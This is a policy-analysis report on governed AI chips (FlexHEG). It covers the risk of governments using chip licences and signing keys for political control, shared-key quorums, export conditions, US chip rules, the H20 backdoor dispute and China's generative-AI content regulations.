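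Petrie and colleagues want the firmware to be open source, so that owners could read an update before installing it. Thousands of people could therefore see a political rule that applied to everyone, but very few would know about a withheld licence. The 2025 overview notes that an issued licence is evidence that it exists, while proving that an authority has not issued one is technically harder. Location checks that double as off-switches create a similar opening for covert control, because whoever runs the server can disable a chip by not replying to it, provided that its requests identify it. By contrast, when a ministry orders a cloud company to close an account, at least one employee knows about the order.

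Governed chips would probably be slower than the police unless licences were very short, and no more reliable at first. But each order would be cheaper, and some orders would be harder to prove. The chips would therefore suit a government that wants to put steady, quiet pressure on many owners better than one that wants to stop a single project immediately.

### Inspectors and the electricity supply

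A defender of Petrie and colleagues can reply that a police state does not need quiet pressure. Large-scale AI computing happens in a few large data centers, and the government can send inspectors to them or cut off their electricity.

This reply is strong for training. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, and Epoch AI puts the total consumption of an AI data centre at roughly twice that of its chips, so the university's 512 accelerators would need about 0.7 megawatts, enough for an electricity company to notice. *The Closing Window* adds that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, although chips are spreading.

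The reply is weaker for running existing models. *The Closing Window* notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs may run on a cluster of only a few. Eight H100s with their cooling would need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower. Inspectors would have trouble finding such a machine, but a chip licence would expire wherever the machine was.

Cutting the power is also a crude measure in a building that many customers share, because it would shut down hospitals and state companies along with the ministry's target. The ministry would do better to have the cloud company close the target's account. In a university's own machine room, the ministry could cut the power without harming anyone else.

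The nearest real test of these methods is China's June 2021 ban on bitcoin mining, which uses specialised computers that consume a lot of electricity. CryptoSlate's *China makes a comeback in the Bitcoin mining scene* reported that China's measured share of the world's mining power fell to zero in July and August. It was back to about a fifth by the end of the year, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributed the recovery to covert operations. Miners had scattered into small sites, used off-grid electricity, and disguised their location with overseas proxies, so the measured zero was probably too low. A Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025) put China's share at 14% in October 2025.

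China's government failed to end bitcoin mining after banning it, despite having a large police force and great influence over electricity supply. Inspectors and power cuts are therefore not always enough. But bitcoin mining is unusually easy to hide, because each machine can work almost alone, whereas the chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly. Beijing's stated reasons for the ban were financial stability and energy conservation, and it may not have pursued miners as hard as it would pursue a political opponent. Chip rules would have worked on machines bought before the ban only if those machines had needed a government licence from the day of sale.

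### A case that would decide the matter

The best evidence against Petrie and colleagues would be a documented case in which an authoritarian government tried to stop a particular computing job for political reasons, using its existing powers, and failed. The records would need to show that officials knew about the job and made a serious attempt to stop it, such as ordering the cloud company to shut it down or raiding the building. The job would also have to depend on chips that the proposed rules would cover, because otherwise a licence requirement would have failed too.

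No such case involving AI accelerators seems to be public. If cloud companies and universities obeyed political orders promptly and completely, that would support Petrie and colleagues on what governments are able to do. It would not settle whether the effort involved holds governments back, because a government that leaves a minor laboratory alone to avoid that effort never makes an attempt that could fail. To test that, researchers would need to see whether a government pursued more targets after it acquired an easier way to reach them.

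## The case that shared keys and export conditions would prevent misuse

A government's ability to misuse governed chips may depend on who can change the chips' rules and on the terms of sale. If every new rule needed signatures from several countries, a ministry could not write one on its own. If the exporting country issued the chip licences, it could stop renewing them for a buyer that used the chips for repression. On this view, engineers and trade officials could prevent most misuse through decisions they make before the chips ship.

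The FlexHEG designers have worked out the engineering safeguards in some detail, but the argument about exporters is much less developed. The evidence on that argument comes from other kinds of equipment.

### The proposed safeguards

Petrie and colleagues suggest four measures against overreach by governments, which designers could combine:

- Laws, perhaps constitutional ones, would limit the kinds of rules that governments may put on chips.
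- An international body would approve only rules that international security requires, and chips would reject any update without signatures from a quorum of its members.
- Owners would choose when to update, but up-to-date chips would not work with outdated ones. They might, for example, withhold the most advanced models from them.
- Owners could always return to a minimal rule set, such as one that limits the size of a cluster and nothing else.

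The same report also calls for open-source code and a ban on reporting without the owner's consent. Owners could compile the firmware themselves from the published code.

Petrie and colleagues are unsure whether the incentives to update would be strong enough. A university with no use for the newest models, for instance, would lose little by staying on old rules.

### When the government controls the owner

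Most of these measures protect a chip's owner against key holders in other countries. An authoritarian government at home is harder to guard against, because it can give the owner orders.

Legal limits would do the least. A government that can rewrite its constitution or ignore its courts can also ignore a clause about chips.

The quorum would do more to prevent misuse. Suppose five governments hold the keys, and one of them wants the chips at a particular university to run only approved models. It would have to show the update to the others and persuade enough of them to sign. But a high quorum also makes it easier to block updates. If an update needs *k* out of *n* signatures, any *n* − *k* + 1 key holders can block it, and chips that depend on regular updates would then stop working.

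| Signatures needed, out of five | Governments needed to impose a rule | Governments needed to make chips lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring every key holder to sign gives the best protection against a new political rule, but it lets any one government shut down everybody's chips by refusing to extend the current rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes requiring all the key holders to sign a new rule but letting a smaller number, possibly just one, extend the current rules. However, a government could then agree to stricter rules in public and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres.

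The same paper describes a licence that the local government would issue for each device, and warns that governments could abuse it. Such a licence would bypass the quorum. The paper suggests letting a licence from any one of several major states keep a chip running, so that it would stop only if all of them refused. A foreign government could then keep a laboratory's chips working by sending it a small file by any route, even on a memory stick, though the ministry could still make it a crime to use the file.

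A ministry that failed to get its rule signed could still order the university to run only approved models. The quorum would not prevent that, but the ministry would then depend on the university's staff to carry out the order. Critics fear governed chips partly because the chips would bypass people who might refuse, and the best argument for shared keys seems to be that a quorum would keep those people involved.

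The other safeguards depend more on the owner being free to choose. If owners may decide when to update, a government can order them to update or to wait. It could also check that they obeyed, because a FlexHEG device can attest to the version it is running. *International Security Applications* considers a similar arrangement between states, in which owners report their current rules under threat of retaliation.

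Open-source code would make it hard to hide a political rule in the firmware, although being able to read a rule does not give anyone the right to refuse it. The openness would also be incomplete, because Petrie and colleagues want chips to be able to run safety tests whose content is secret from the AI developer, so that developers cannot train a model to pass. The developer could inspect the program that runs the test but not the test itself, and might see only a pass or a fail. In that case, a company whose model failed could not tell whether the test had found a problem with chemistry or with politics.

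The ban on unreviewed reporting has a similar limit, since a government can order the owner to send the information.

One option for connecting chips into clusters would weaken the ban further. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Petrie and Aarne, describes two methods. In one, each chip looks up its partners' public keys in a local table and reports nothing. In the other, each chip needs an outside authority's permission to connect, and every owner could have to report a cluster's layout before starting work. Petrie and Aarne think these reports could provide useful transparency for international coordination, but they would be just as useful to a domestic security agency.

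### The minimal rule set

Of the safeguards, the permanent right to return to minimal rules would help individuals most directly. *International Security Applications* compares it to a bill of rights, because it would ensure that no one could censor sufficiently small models everywhere. A government could forbid chip owners to use this right and check by attestation that they had not. But the right might still matter if the government tolerated its use, or if the threat came from key holders abroad.

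The cluster limit would work as in the university example: chips would communicate at full speed within a small group and slowly with everything outside it. Petrie and colleagues give no figure for the largest permitted group. They suggest setting the limit so that nobody could usefully combine many small clusters for a dangerously large training run, or matching it to the computing power that people can get without governed chips.

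Suppose the limit is 16 accelerators. A dissident group that runs an open-weight model on a server with eight would not notice it.

A limit of 16 accelerators per cluster would hurt a firm that trains models. With 4,096 accelerators as fast as the university's, such a firm could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven days, but the same run would take almost five years on 16. A firm that only runs finished models for customers would suffer much less, since it could put a copy on each small cluster, and text answers need little bandwidth.

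A government could therefore penalise a firm by ordering it not to install the current update, which would leave the firm's chips on the minimal rules once the old update expired. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips might lift the limit for a workload that a regulator has signed as trusted. If the domestic regulator could sign such exemptions, it could give them to a favoured competitor.

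Early governed chips may not have a minimal rule set. *International Security Applications* calls it technically very challenging for the first versions. *Technical Options* gives one reason, which is that nobody could fix a security flaw in the permanent rules without the owners' cooperation. The level is also hard to choose, because generous minimal rules would leave little to govern and very strict ones would hardly protect anyone.

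### What the designers changed in 2025

David Dalrymple's original idea for FlexHEG offered much stronger protection because it would have left a ministry little to exploit. The chips would enforce an agreed rule set entirely by themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so a later update could not start requiring owners to report to the authorities.

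In 2025, Dalrymple and the other designers concluded in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that fully automatic checking on the chip was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. The main obstacles are technical. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many of the safety properties of advanced models precisely enough for a machine to check them when the owner is trying to cheat.

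Once the chip cannot resolve every question automatically, owners have to share some information with officials. The designers also think nobody could justifiably trust such new hardware without occasional inspections, and inspectors need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. Both concessions give a government information that the original design would have kept from it.

Restricting future rules is also difficult. Engineers would need a formal definition of terms such as "backdoor" and a layer of firmware that nobody could ever change. Even if they had both, whoever set the rules might decline to limit their own power.

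Even if the automatic checks worked perfectly, states might see a binding international rule set as a violation of their sovereignty. The designers also think such a rule set could be less stable than an agreement that relies on verification. They now consider it best to build chips that prove what their owners have done, with no forced updates.

Proponents might also add binding commitments. A chip owner would accept a rule for a fixed period, could not cancel it early, and could prove to others that it was in force. This is meant to let rival states or companies reassure one another without submitting to an outside rule-maker.

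This change has a mixed effect at home. A chip that only verifies has no remote off-switch, so a ministry could not use it to shut down a laboratory. But a government could order a university to make a binding commitment, such as running only approved models for a year. The chips would then enforce the rule even if the university's staff changed their minds. No other country would have to agree unless commitments needed outside signatures. Designers could prevent this by allowing commitments only to rules that a quorum had signed, though that would bring back the outside rule-maker they wanted to avoid.

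### Could exporters restrain repression?

A more ambitious argument is that governed chips could make repression harder. Export controls normally work before delivery, so an exporting country usually can't shut down a surveillance system that has already been delivered. If the chips needed licences that expire, it could forbid political surveillance as a condition of sale and stop renewing the licences of a buyer that broke the condition. With 90-day licences and evenly spread expiry dates, half the buyer's chips would stop working within 45 days and all of them within 90.

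The exporter could also supply less trusted countries only with AI models locked to approved devices. Ammann and Dalrymple argue more broadly, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, that checks in hardware could ease the conflict between wide access to AI and security. An exporter that now has to choose between selling freely and not selling might welcome the option of selling with conditions.

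This would be a real change in what exporters can do, but the exporter would have to find out about the surveillance and be willing to act.

Surveillance is hard for a chip to recognise, because matching faces for the secret police takes much the same arithmetic as sorting holiday photographs. The FlexHEG papers give similar examples, in which a chip cannot distinguish searching for software flaws to repair them from searching for flaws to exploit them, or a drone dropping packages from one dropping bombs.

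Workload classifiers could be used to identify forbidden workloads, but *Technical Options* warns that they could miss some and flag permitted ones. Users could also keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but it would conflict with the promise of open code.

Even a good classifier would produce mostly false alarms if surveillance were rare. Suppose exported chips run 10,000 jobs in a week, of which 100 are political surveillance, and the classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the surveillance jobs and 495 of the others, so only 16% of the flagged jobs are surveillance. The exporter would then have to question hundreds of innocent owners, some of whom would not want to reveal their work. The 95% figure is also generous, because it is roughly what classifiers have achieved with cooperative users on the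 easier task of spotting AI training.

The exporter could instead base licences on who would own the chips, and refuse them to police forces. This is much simpler, but the police could rent computing power from a commercial cloud company. If the exporter then cut off the cloud company, it would also cut off the hospitals that use it, and perhaps the dissidents the exporter meant to protect.

The permanent minimal rule set further weakens the exporter's control, because it would always let a police station, as well as a dissident, run a small model on a small cluster. A facial-recognition system that fitted within the limit would keep running after the exporter withdrew its licence. Designers cannot use the same chip to protect small users from every authority and to let exporters switch off small repressive systems.

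### What exporters did about surveillance technology

The closest precedent for the trade conditions is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among states that export weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It had 41 members in 2013. As Guest explained for SciDev.Net, the arrangement does not ban exports of the listed technologies. Companies need a licence from their own government, which reports transfers to the other members. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), an American think tank, members cannot veto one another's export decisions.

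After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and campaigners reported that European and American companies had supplied surveillance equipment to governments in the Middle East and North Africa. In some cases, security forces used it in connection with torture and arbitrary arrest. Wassenaar's members added equipment for intercepting mobile phones to their export control list in December 2012. A year later, they added intrusion software, which secretly monitors or controls a computer or phone, and systems for monitoring internet traffic. In *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Privacy International said it hoped licensing officials would now give human rights enough weight.

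The new controls had a weak basis for protecting human rights. Wassenaar members justified them on grounds of international and regional security, as Bromley notes in *Human rights, the European Union and dual-use export controls*, a survey for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Under Wassenaar's guidance on weapons, exporters should consider whether a buyer might use the weapons to violate human rights, but the guidance on dual-use goods does not mention human rights. EU law did require member states to consider human rights, but governments had little clear guidance and applied the requirement unevenly.

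The definitions in the controls on intrusion software also caused problems. Security researchers feared that the wording covered the tools they use to test networks and the information they exchange about software flaws. After the United States published its draft rules in May 2015, the industry objected so strongly that the government delayed them. In 2016 the United States proposed removing the controls on technology for developing intrusion software, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Other members resisted, and since Wassenaar can change its list only by consensus, it made only minor adjustments that year. Members also failed to agree in 2016 on German proposals to control two more kinds of surveillance system, both of which raised mainly human rights concerns.

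At least one company, Gamma Group, reportedly moved its intrusion software work to countries outside the arrangement, but most companies seem to have accepted the controls.

A rule against "surveillance workloads" on AI chips would probably face the same dispute over definitions, because it would have to distinguish police systems from ordinary image recognition. Any group of exporters that included an authoritarian state would also struggle to agree on human-rights conditions. Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and took part in its 2013 consensus.

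Exporting governments can control advanced chips more easily than intrusion software in one way, because a small software company can move its staff to another country, while makers of advanced chips depend on a few enormously expensive factories. Exporting governments have also acted more firmly against particular countries. In 2011 and 2012, the EU extended its embargoes on Syria and Iran to cover every main type of surveillance system, along with restrictions on telecommunications networks. This suggests that exporting governments might withdraw chip licences from a government they already treated as an adversary, though they would probably be slower to withdraw them from an ally or a large customer.

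Bromley's account stops in 2016, while the EU was still reviewing its rules, so it cannot show whether later controls worked better. It also covers decisions that officials make once, before a shipment leaves. With chip licences, officials would have to decide again every few months, and each refusal could damage relations with a government whose banks and hospitals used the same chips.

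## Who would hold the keys in states that import or make chips

Most political uses of governed chips depend on who has the signing keys. If a state imports its chips, the exporter may keep every key, or the state may negotiate a share of the authority. A state that makes its own chips can decide who holds the keys. The evidence comes from how governments and companies handle the weaker controls that already exist.

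### When the exporter holds the keys

In November 2026, Washington and NVIDIA tightened their control over foreign cloud companies without using any signing keys. The US export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said its 19 November rule was meant to stop buyers from evading export restrictions by remotely using chips in other countries' data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement for a data centre's chips depends on how much computing power it provides to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo.

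The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000 units, and the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. A data centre that rents 1,000 of them to Chinese companies could get below the threshold by dropping a quarter of that business. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers over several connected sites.

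Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence for those customers or "face future export restrictions". That threat applies to chips they have not yet bought, and BIS has no switch to turn off the ones already installed.

NVIDIA has added its own conditions. It requires non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, is applying the new American rules worldwide, and will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that the company had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, providers in that region reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

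None of this gives a government in Southeast Asia authority over the chips on its territory. The BIS rule also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted most sales to companies with American headquarters. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore buy chips more easily than a Malaysian one. A government could most easily direct a national operator, but that operator is also the buyer most exposed to US licensing decisions.

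The Chip Security Act would extend the same arrangement. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, the 2025 draft would let the US Commerce Secretary monitor how buyers use exported chips and require exporters to report signs of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The draft also ruled out features that could disable a chip without due process. CSIS mentions no role for the importing country's government.

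Local officials could still demand a provider's Fleet Intelligence records, but they would learn more from its customer files. The American rule requires a provider to find out where its large customers' parent companies are based, and a local security agency could ask for the files containing that information.

Chip importers have much to lose under these rules. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips in overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. NVIDIA also stopped shipping its H200 chip to China, although the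 Trump administration had approved some sales. Chinese officials had no say in their companies' loss of that computing power.

An exporter's controls can still strengthen an authoritarian government indirectly. The BIS rule classifies companies by where they are headquartered, so a Chinese start-up that had fallen out with officials would lose access to foreign computing power just as a state favourite would. Companies that can no longer rent computing power abroad have to rent it at home, where the government has authority over the cloud providers. Beijing doesn't seem to see this as a benefit. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions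 on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

### When the importer gets a share of the authority

The United Arab Emirates has obtained far better terms. On 10 July 2026, the United States began letting the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced AI chips without export licences (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters). The approved companies include the Emirati AI firms G42 and Core42, and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. The Commerce Department cited the country's help against Iran and its large investments in the United States as reasons.

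G42 is building the largest computing centre outside the United States. It is now allowed to buy unlimited chips but must become an American company within nine months, according to Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an analysis in the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*. Critics cited in the analysis worry that G42 could rent the computing power to China. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, think it is unclear what the United States received in return.

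The reported terms cover who may receive chips. Exempting G42 from export licences, which are permissions to ship chips, does not let G42 issue the chip licences that would keep those chips running. On these terms, the Emirati government has gained a lot of computing power but no special authority over the chips' rules.

A state hardly needs signing authority inside a data centre it controls, since the operator decides who gets an account. It would matter more for chips that universities and companies keep in their own buildings. A future agreement could grant the local operator any of the following powers.

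| What the local operator controls | What a government could do through it | Signing key needed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts | Exclude a university from the national data centre | None |
| Usage records | See how much computing power each customer uses | None |
| Renewal of chip licences | Shut down chips in the university's own building | A key for licences |
| Policy updates | Set new limits on what those chips may do | A key for rules |

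The exporter could delegate licence renewals to the operator without giving up its own key. It would sign a certificate allowing the operator's key to renew licences for certain chips until a set date. Each chip would check the exporter's signature on the certificate and then the operator's signature on the licence. Websites prove their identity to browsers with a similar chain of signatures. The exporter could forbid the operator to change any rules and could let the certificate expire if the operator misbehaved.

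If an exporter let the importing government renew chip licences, even just to save paperwork, that government would have enough control to close a laboratory. The exporter could guard against this by keeping the right to renew licences itself, provided it was willing to overrule a government it had chosen to trust.

If G42 does become an American company, American law would govern how it used its keys, but its buildings and many of its staff would remain under Emirati law. Emirati officials could put pressure on any employees in Abu Dhabi who could renew licences. That pressure would achieve much less if only a machine in Virginia could sign the renewals. An agreement that named an American key holder would therefore protect Emirati users only if it also prevented anyone in the Emirates from signing renewals.

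Saudi Arabia is also buying American accelerators for large data centres, and it raises the same issue. The number of chips in such an agreement matters less here than whether any clause lets someone in the country issue chip licences or approve policy updates.

### The H20 dispute

China's government has objected strongly to chips that a foreign power might control, most openly to the H20, an AI chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. In July the Trump administration reversed a restriction on H20 sales, and its AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips.

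Chinese officials responded within days. On 21 July, the Ministry of State Security warned that manufacturers might use deliberate backdoors to control some foreign chips and devices remotely, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The ministry suggested that people in key confidential positions could use "controllable" chips and operating systems made in China.

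Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20 and submit supporting material. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that unnamed American AI experts had disclosed that NVIDIA's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature (Xinhua, 2025).

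The regulator's statement gave no technical evidence that the H20 had either function. A company may know how to build a feature without having put it in a particular product. The claim that the technology is mature is plausible for tracking but doubtful for remote shutdown, going by Ansari's later ratings.

NVIDIA denied the charge on the day of the summons. A spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2025) said its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". The company's August post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, went further and was also aimed at Americans who wanted such controls. It called a built-in kill switch a gift to hackers and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

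In the same post, NVIDIA accepted monitoring software as long as customers knew about it and consented, and distinguished a hardware backdoor from "optional software features, controlled by the user". Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that NVIDIA introduced its location service later that year and again said there was no kill switch. That denial still stands, but the service became mandatory for non-US neoclouds in November 2026, little more than a year after NVIDIA promised that monitoring would be optional. A company that has to install the software to keep its supplier has given only weak consent.

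The dispute also suggests how China might pressure a foreign key holder. A summons is not itself a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the largest likely fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a negligible sum for NVIDIA. A formal cybersecurity review could do far more damage. In 2023, the CAC took 51 days to review the American memory-chip maker Micron and ruled that it had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

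Beijing could use the same threat to demand signing keys or a veto over policy updates. In July 2025, it asked NVIDIA for explanations and documents, but it is not known to have asked for keys. The threat would work only on a company that wanted to sell in China and whose government would let it comply. A company that has already stopped shipping there has fewer sales to lose, and Washington would be very unlikely to let an American chipmaker hand over keys.

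### Does distrust lead to refusal or to a domestic version?

Beijing's complaints may mean that it objects to anyone having remote control over data-centre chips, in which case it should keep such functions out of Chinese chips too. Or it may object only to foreigners having that control and be content for a Chinese authority to have it.

The security ministry recommended chips that are "controllable" as well as Chinese. In context, "controllable" mostly means free of foreign interference, and Geopolitechs reports no request for a ministry to control anyone's chips, so the advice is only weak evidence for the second reading.

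Beijing also had commercial reasons to complain. American officials had described the H20 as a fourth-tier chip and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Those remarks made many people in China more suspicious of the chip. A government that wanted to help Huawei might have talked about backdoors whether or not it feared them. The dispute is good evidence that Beijing will use the backdoor issue against a foreign supplier, but rather weak evidence about what it would put in a Chinese chip.

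Distrust has not led Chinese buyers to refuse American chips either. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents, which found projects and equipment deals worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) tied to restricted NVIDIA processors. The buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments. The total includes planned as well as completed installations, so it does not show how many chips arrived. These buyers evidently wanted the computing power more than they feared a backdoor. If NVIDIA's denial is true, though, H100s and H200s have no kill switch, so buying them did not mean accepting foreign control. Nobody has yet had to choose between a foreign chip with a working off-switch and no chip at all.

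CSIS expects that American tracking requirements could also push buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe towards suppliers that seem more neutral. It compares the situation to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of American control over its software. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly warns "middle powers" not to entrust their security to AI systems they do not control. These are a prediction and a recommendation, and neither source offers sales figures. Leading accelerators also have fewer substitutes than fighter jets, so a government that dislikes the terms might still buy them.

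A government that buys untracked chips to escape a foreign key holder may never appoint a domestic one, so a wish for independence does not by itself lead to political control at home. China has practical reasons to hesitate before appointing one. NVIDIA's argument about hackers applies to a Chinese key as much as to an American one, because a foreign intelligence service that stole the Chinese key might be able to shut down data centres across the country. Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips, and any rule that wrongly stopped some chips from working would make the shortage worse. Chinese chipmakers that hope to sell abroad would face the question that China put to NVIDIA, unless they shipped a separate version without the controls.

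In 1993 the United States introduced its own domestic scheme, the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted communications while letting the government obtain the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the design, and according to CSIS, European and Asian companies began selling rival products by advertising their privacy. An authoritarian government might get further by banning such rivals, but a ban would not remove flaws in the design, and researchers in other countries could still look for them.

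### When the state makes its own chips

China is the clearest example of an authoritarian state that could choose its own key holder, because Chinese companies, including Huawei and Alibaba, make AI accelerators. In September 2026, Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. According to CSIS, Beijing has used American export controls to justify heavy investment in two smaller chipmakers, Biren and Moore Threads.

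Chips from these companies would remove the main obstacle an importing state faces. The Chinese authorities can summon the makers under the same laws they used against NVIDIA, and can do much more to them if they refuse. Unlike an American company, Huawei can't realistically leave the Chinese market.

Even a ministry with power over a Chinese chipmaker could impose chip licences on its accelerators only if the hardware or firmware checked for them, and if the chips accepted a signature from the ministry or from a company that obeyed it. The statements in the H20 dispute concern American products, so they don't show whether Huawei's or Alibaba's chips meet either condition. Alibaba's boast about the V900 concerns only its performance. This report therefore leaves open whether any Chinese accelerator can enforce a remote policy, or whether anyone plans to make one that does. Domestic manufacture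 alone is not evidence of either.

Ordinary features could also look like political controls. Data-centre staff can switch off servers remotely, and manufacturers commonly sign firmware. A report that a Chinese accelerator "can be shut down remotely" would be weak evidence of political control without details of who could do so and whether the owner could prevent it.

If Beijing wanted such controls, it might not have to wait for new hardware. A Chinese chipmaker could try Petrie and Aarne's suggested firmware rewrite on chips it had already sold. Owners could decline the update, at least until the maker withdrew support or the government made it compulsory.

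### What would settle who holds the keys

The most convincing evidence would be a Chinese procurement rule or compulsory technical standard that required accelerators to accept signed policy updates and named a domestic authority as key holder. A procurement rule might cover only government purchases, while a compulsory standard could also cover private firms and universities. Either document would need to be precise, because a requirement for "secure and controllable" chips could mean only Chinese components and signed firmware.

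A patent would be weaker evidence, since companies patent many ideas that they never use. It would be stronger if it described a regulator's server issuing licences to accelerators, and stronger still if the same design then appeared in a product manual. For the Gulf states, the useful document would be the full text of a chip agreement, including any annex on who operates the licensing system and where its keys are held.

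Engineers could also examine the public keys stored in an accelerator to see how many signers it accepts. A second, unexplained key would be suspicious. But the public keys alone would not identify who held the matching private keys, because a ministry's key looks just like a manufacturer's.

A simpler test would be to run an accelerator for a year without a network connection or updates. If it stopped on a fixed date and restarted after receiving a signed file, it would have an expiring licence. If it ran normally all year, it probably would not. A later firmware update could add one, though, so the engineers would have to repeat the test.

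## What chip rules would add to China's control of cloud services and AI models

Chinese officials already regulate the answers that public AI services may give, collect data on the country's computing power, and influence which chips companies buy. A chip rule that gave Beijing the signing keys for the accelerators in Chinese data centres would add to these controls only where it reached people or machines that they miss.

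### Rules for public AI services

Seven government bodies, led by the CAC, issued China's main rules for generative AI in July 2023. The rules, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), make a company that offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the mainland public legally responsible for that content as its producer. The content must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", and the list of banned material begins with inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system.

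A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through model filing, which means a security assessment and registration with the authorities. Companies must explain their training data and algorithms if inspectors ask. A company that finds a customer using its service for illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off the customer, keep the records, and report the activity to officials. If a company refuses to correct a violation, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

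The same rules forbid companies from passing users' questions to others "illegally". That wording protects users from a company that sells their data, but it allows companies to hand over the questions if the police lawfully demand them.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice about new filings. Another 955 applications had registered with local regulators, a separate procedure for products that call a filed model instead of running their own. Products must display the name and number of the model they use. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings grew by two-thirds in ten months, and registrations more than doubled.

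Foreign companies also file their AI services with the CAC. Apple completed filing for the AI features on its tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If a service run from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it. China's internet filters already block most people from using ChatGPT, and the leading American developers do not offer their chatbots on the mainland. Some people still reach these chatbots through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country.

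### Ten thousand keywords

A national standard in force since November 2025 quantifies the political requirements. It lists 31 risks, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Eight concern content that violates socialist core values, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and accuracy.

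To assess a service against these risks, a company should build and maintain:

- a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week;
- at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer;
- at least 500 questions that it should not refuse.

The questions a model should not refuse include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

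The company chooses the keywords itself. It needs at least 200 for each of the eight political and moral risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination, but these minimums add up to only 2,500 of the 10,000. Letting companies choose means officials don't have to keep a central list, and a nervous company may ban more keywords than officials would have asked for.

At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Because a model that passes can still give unacceptable answers, companies must also scan what users type, employ people to monitor the service, and suspend users who keep entering banned material.

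The "T" in the standard's code, GB/T 45654, means it is recommended, not compulsory. But it is meant to support the filing process, so a company that wants to file has good reason to follow it. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025), which covers a group of these standards, links them to the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable and describes the extent of companies' future compliance as uncertain.

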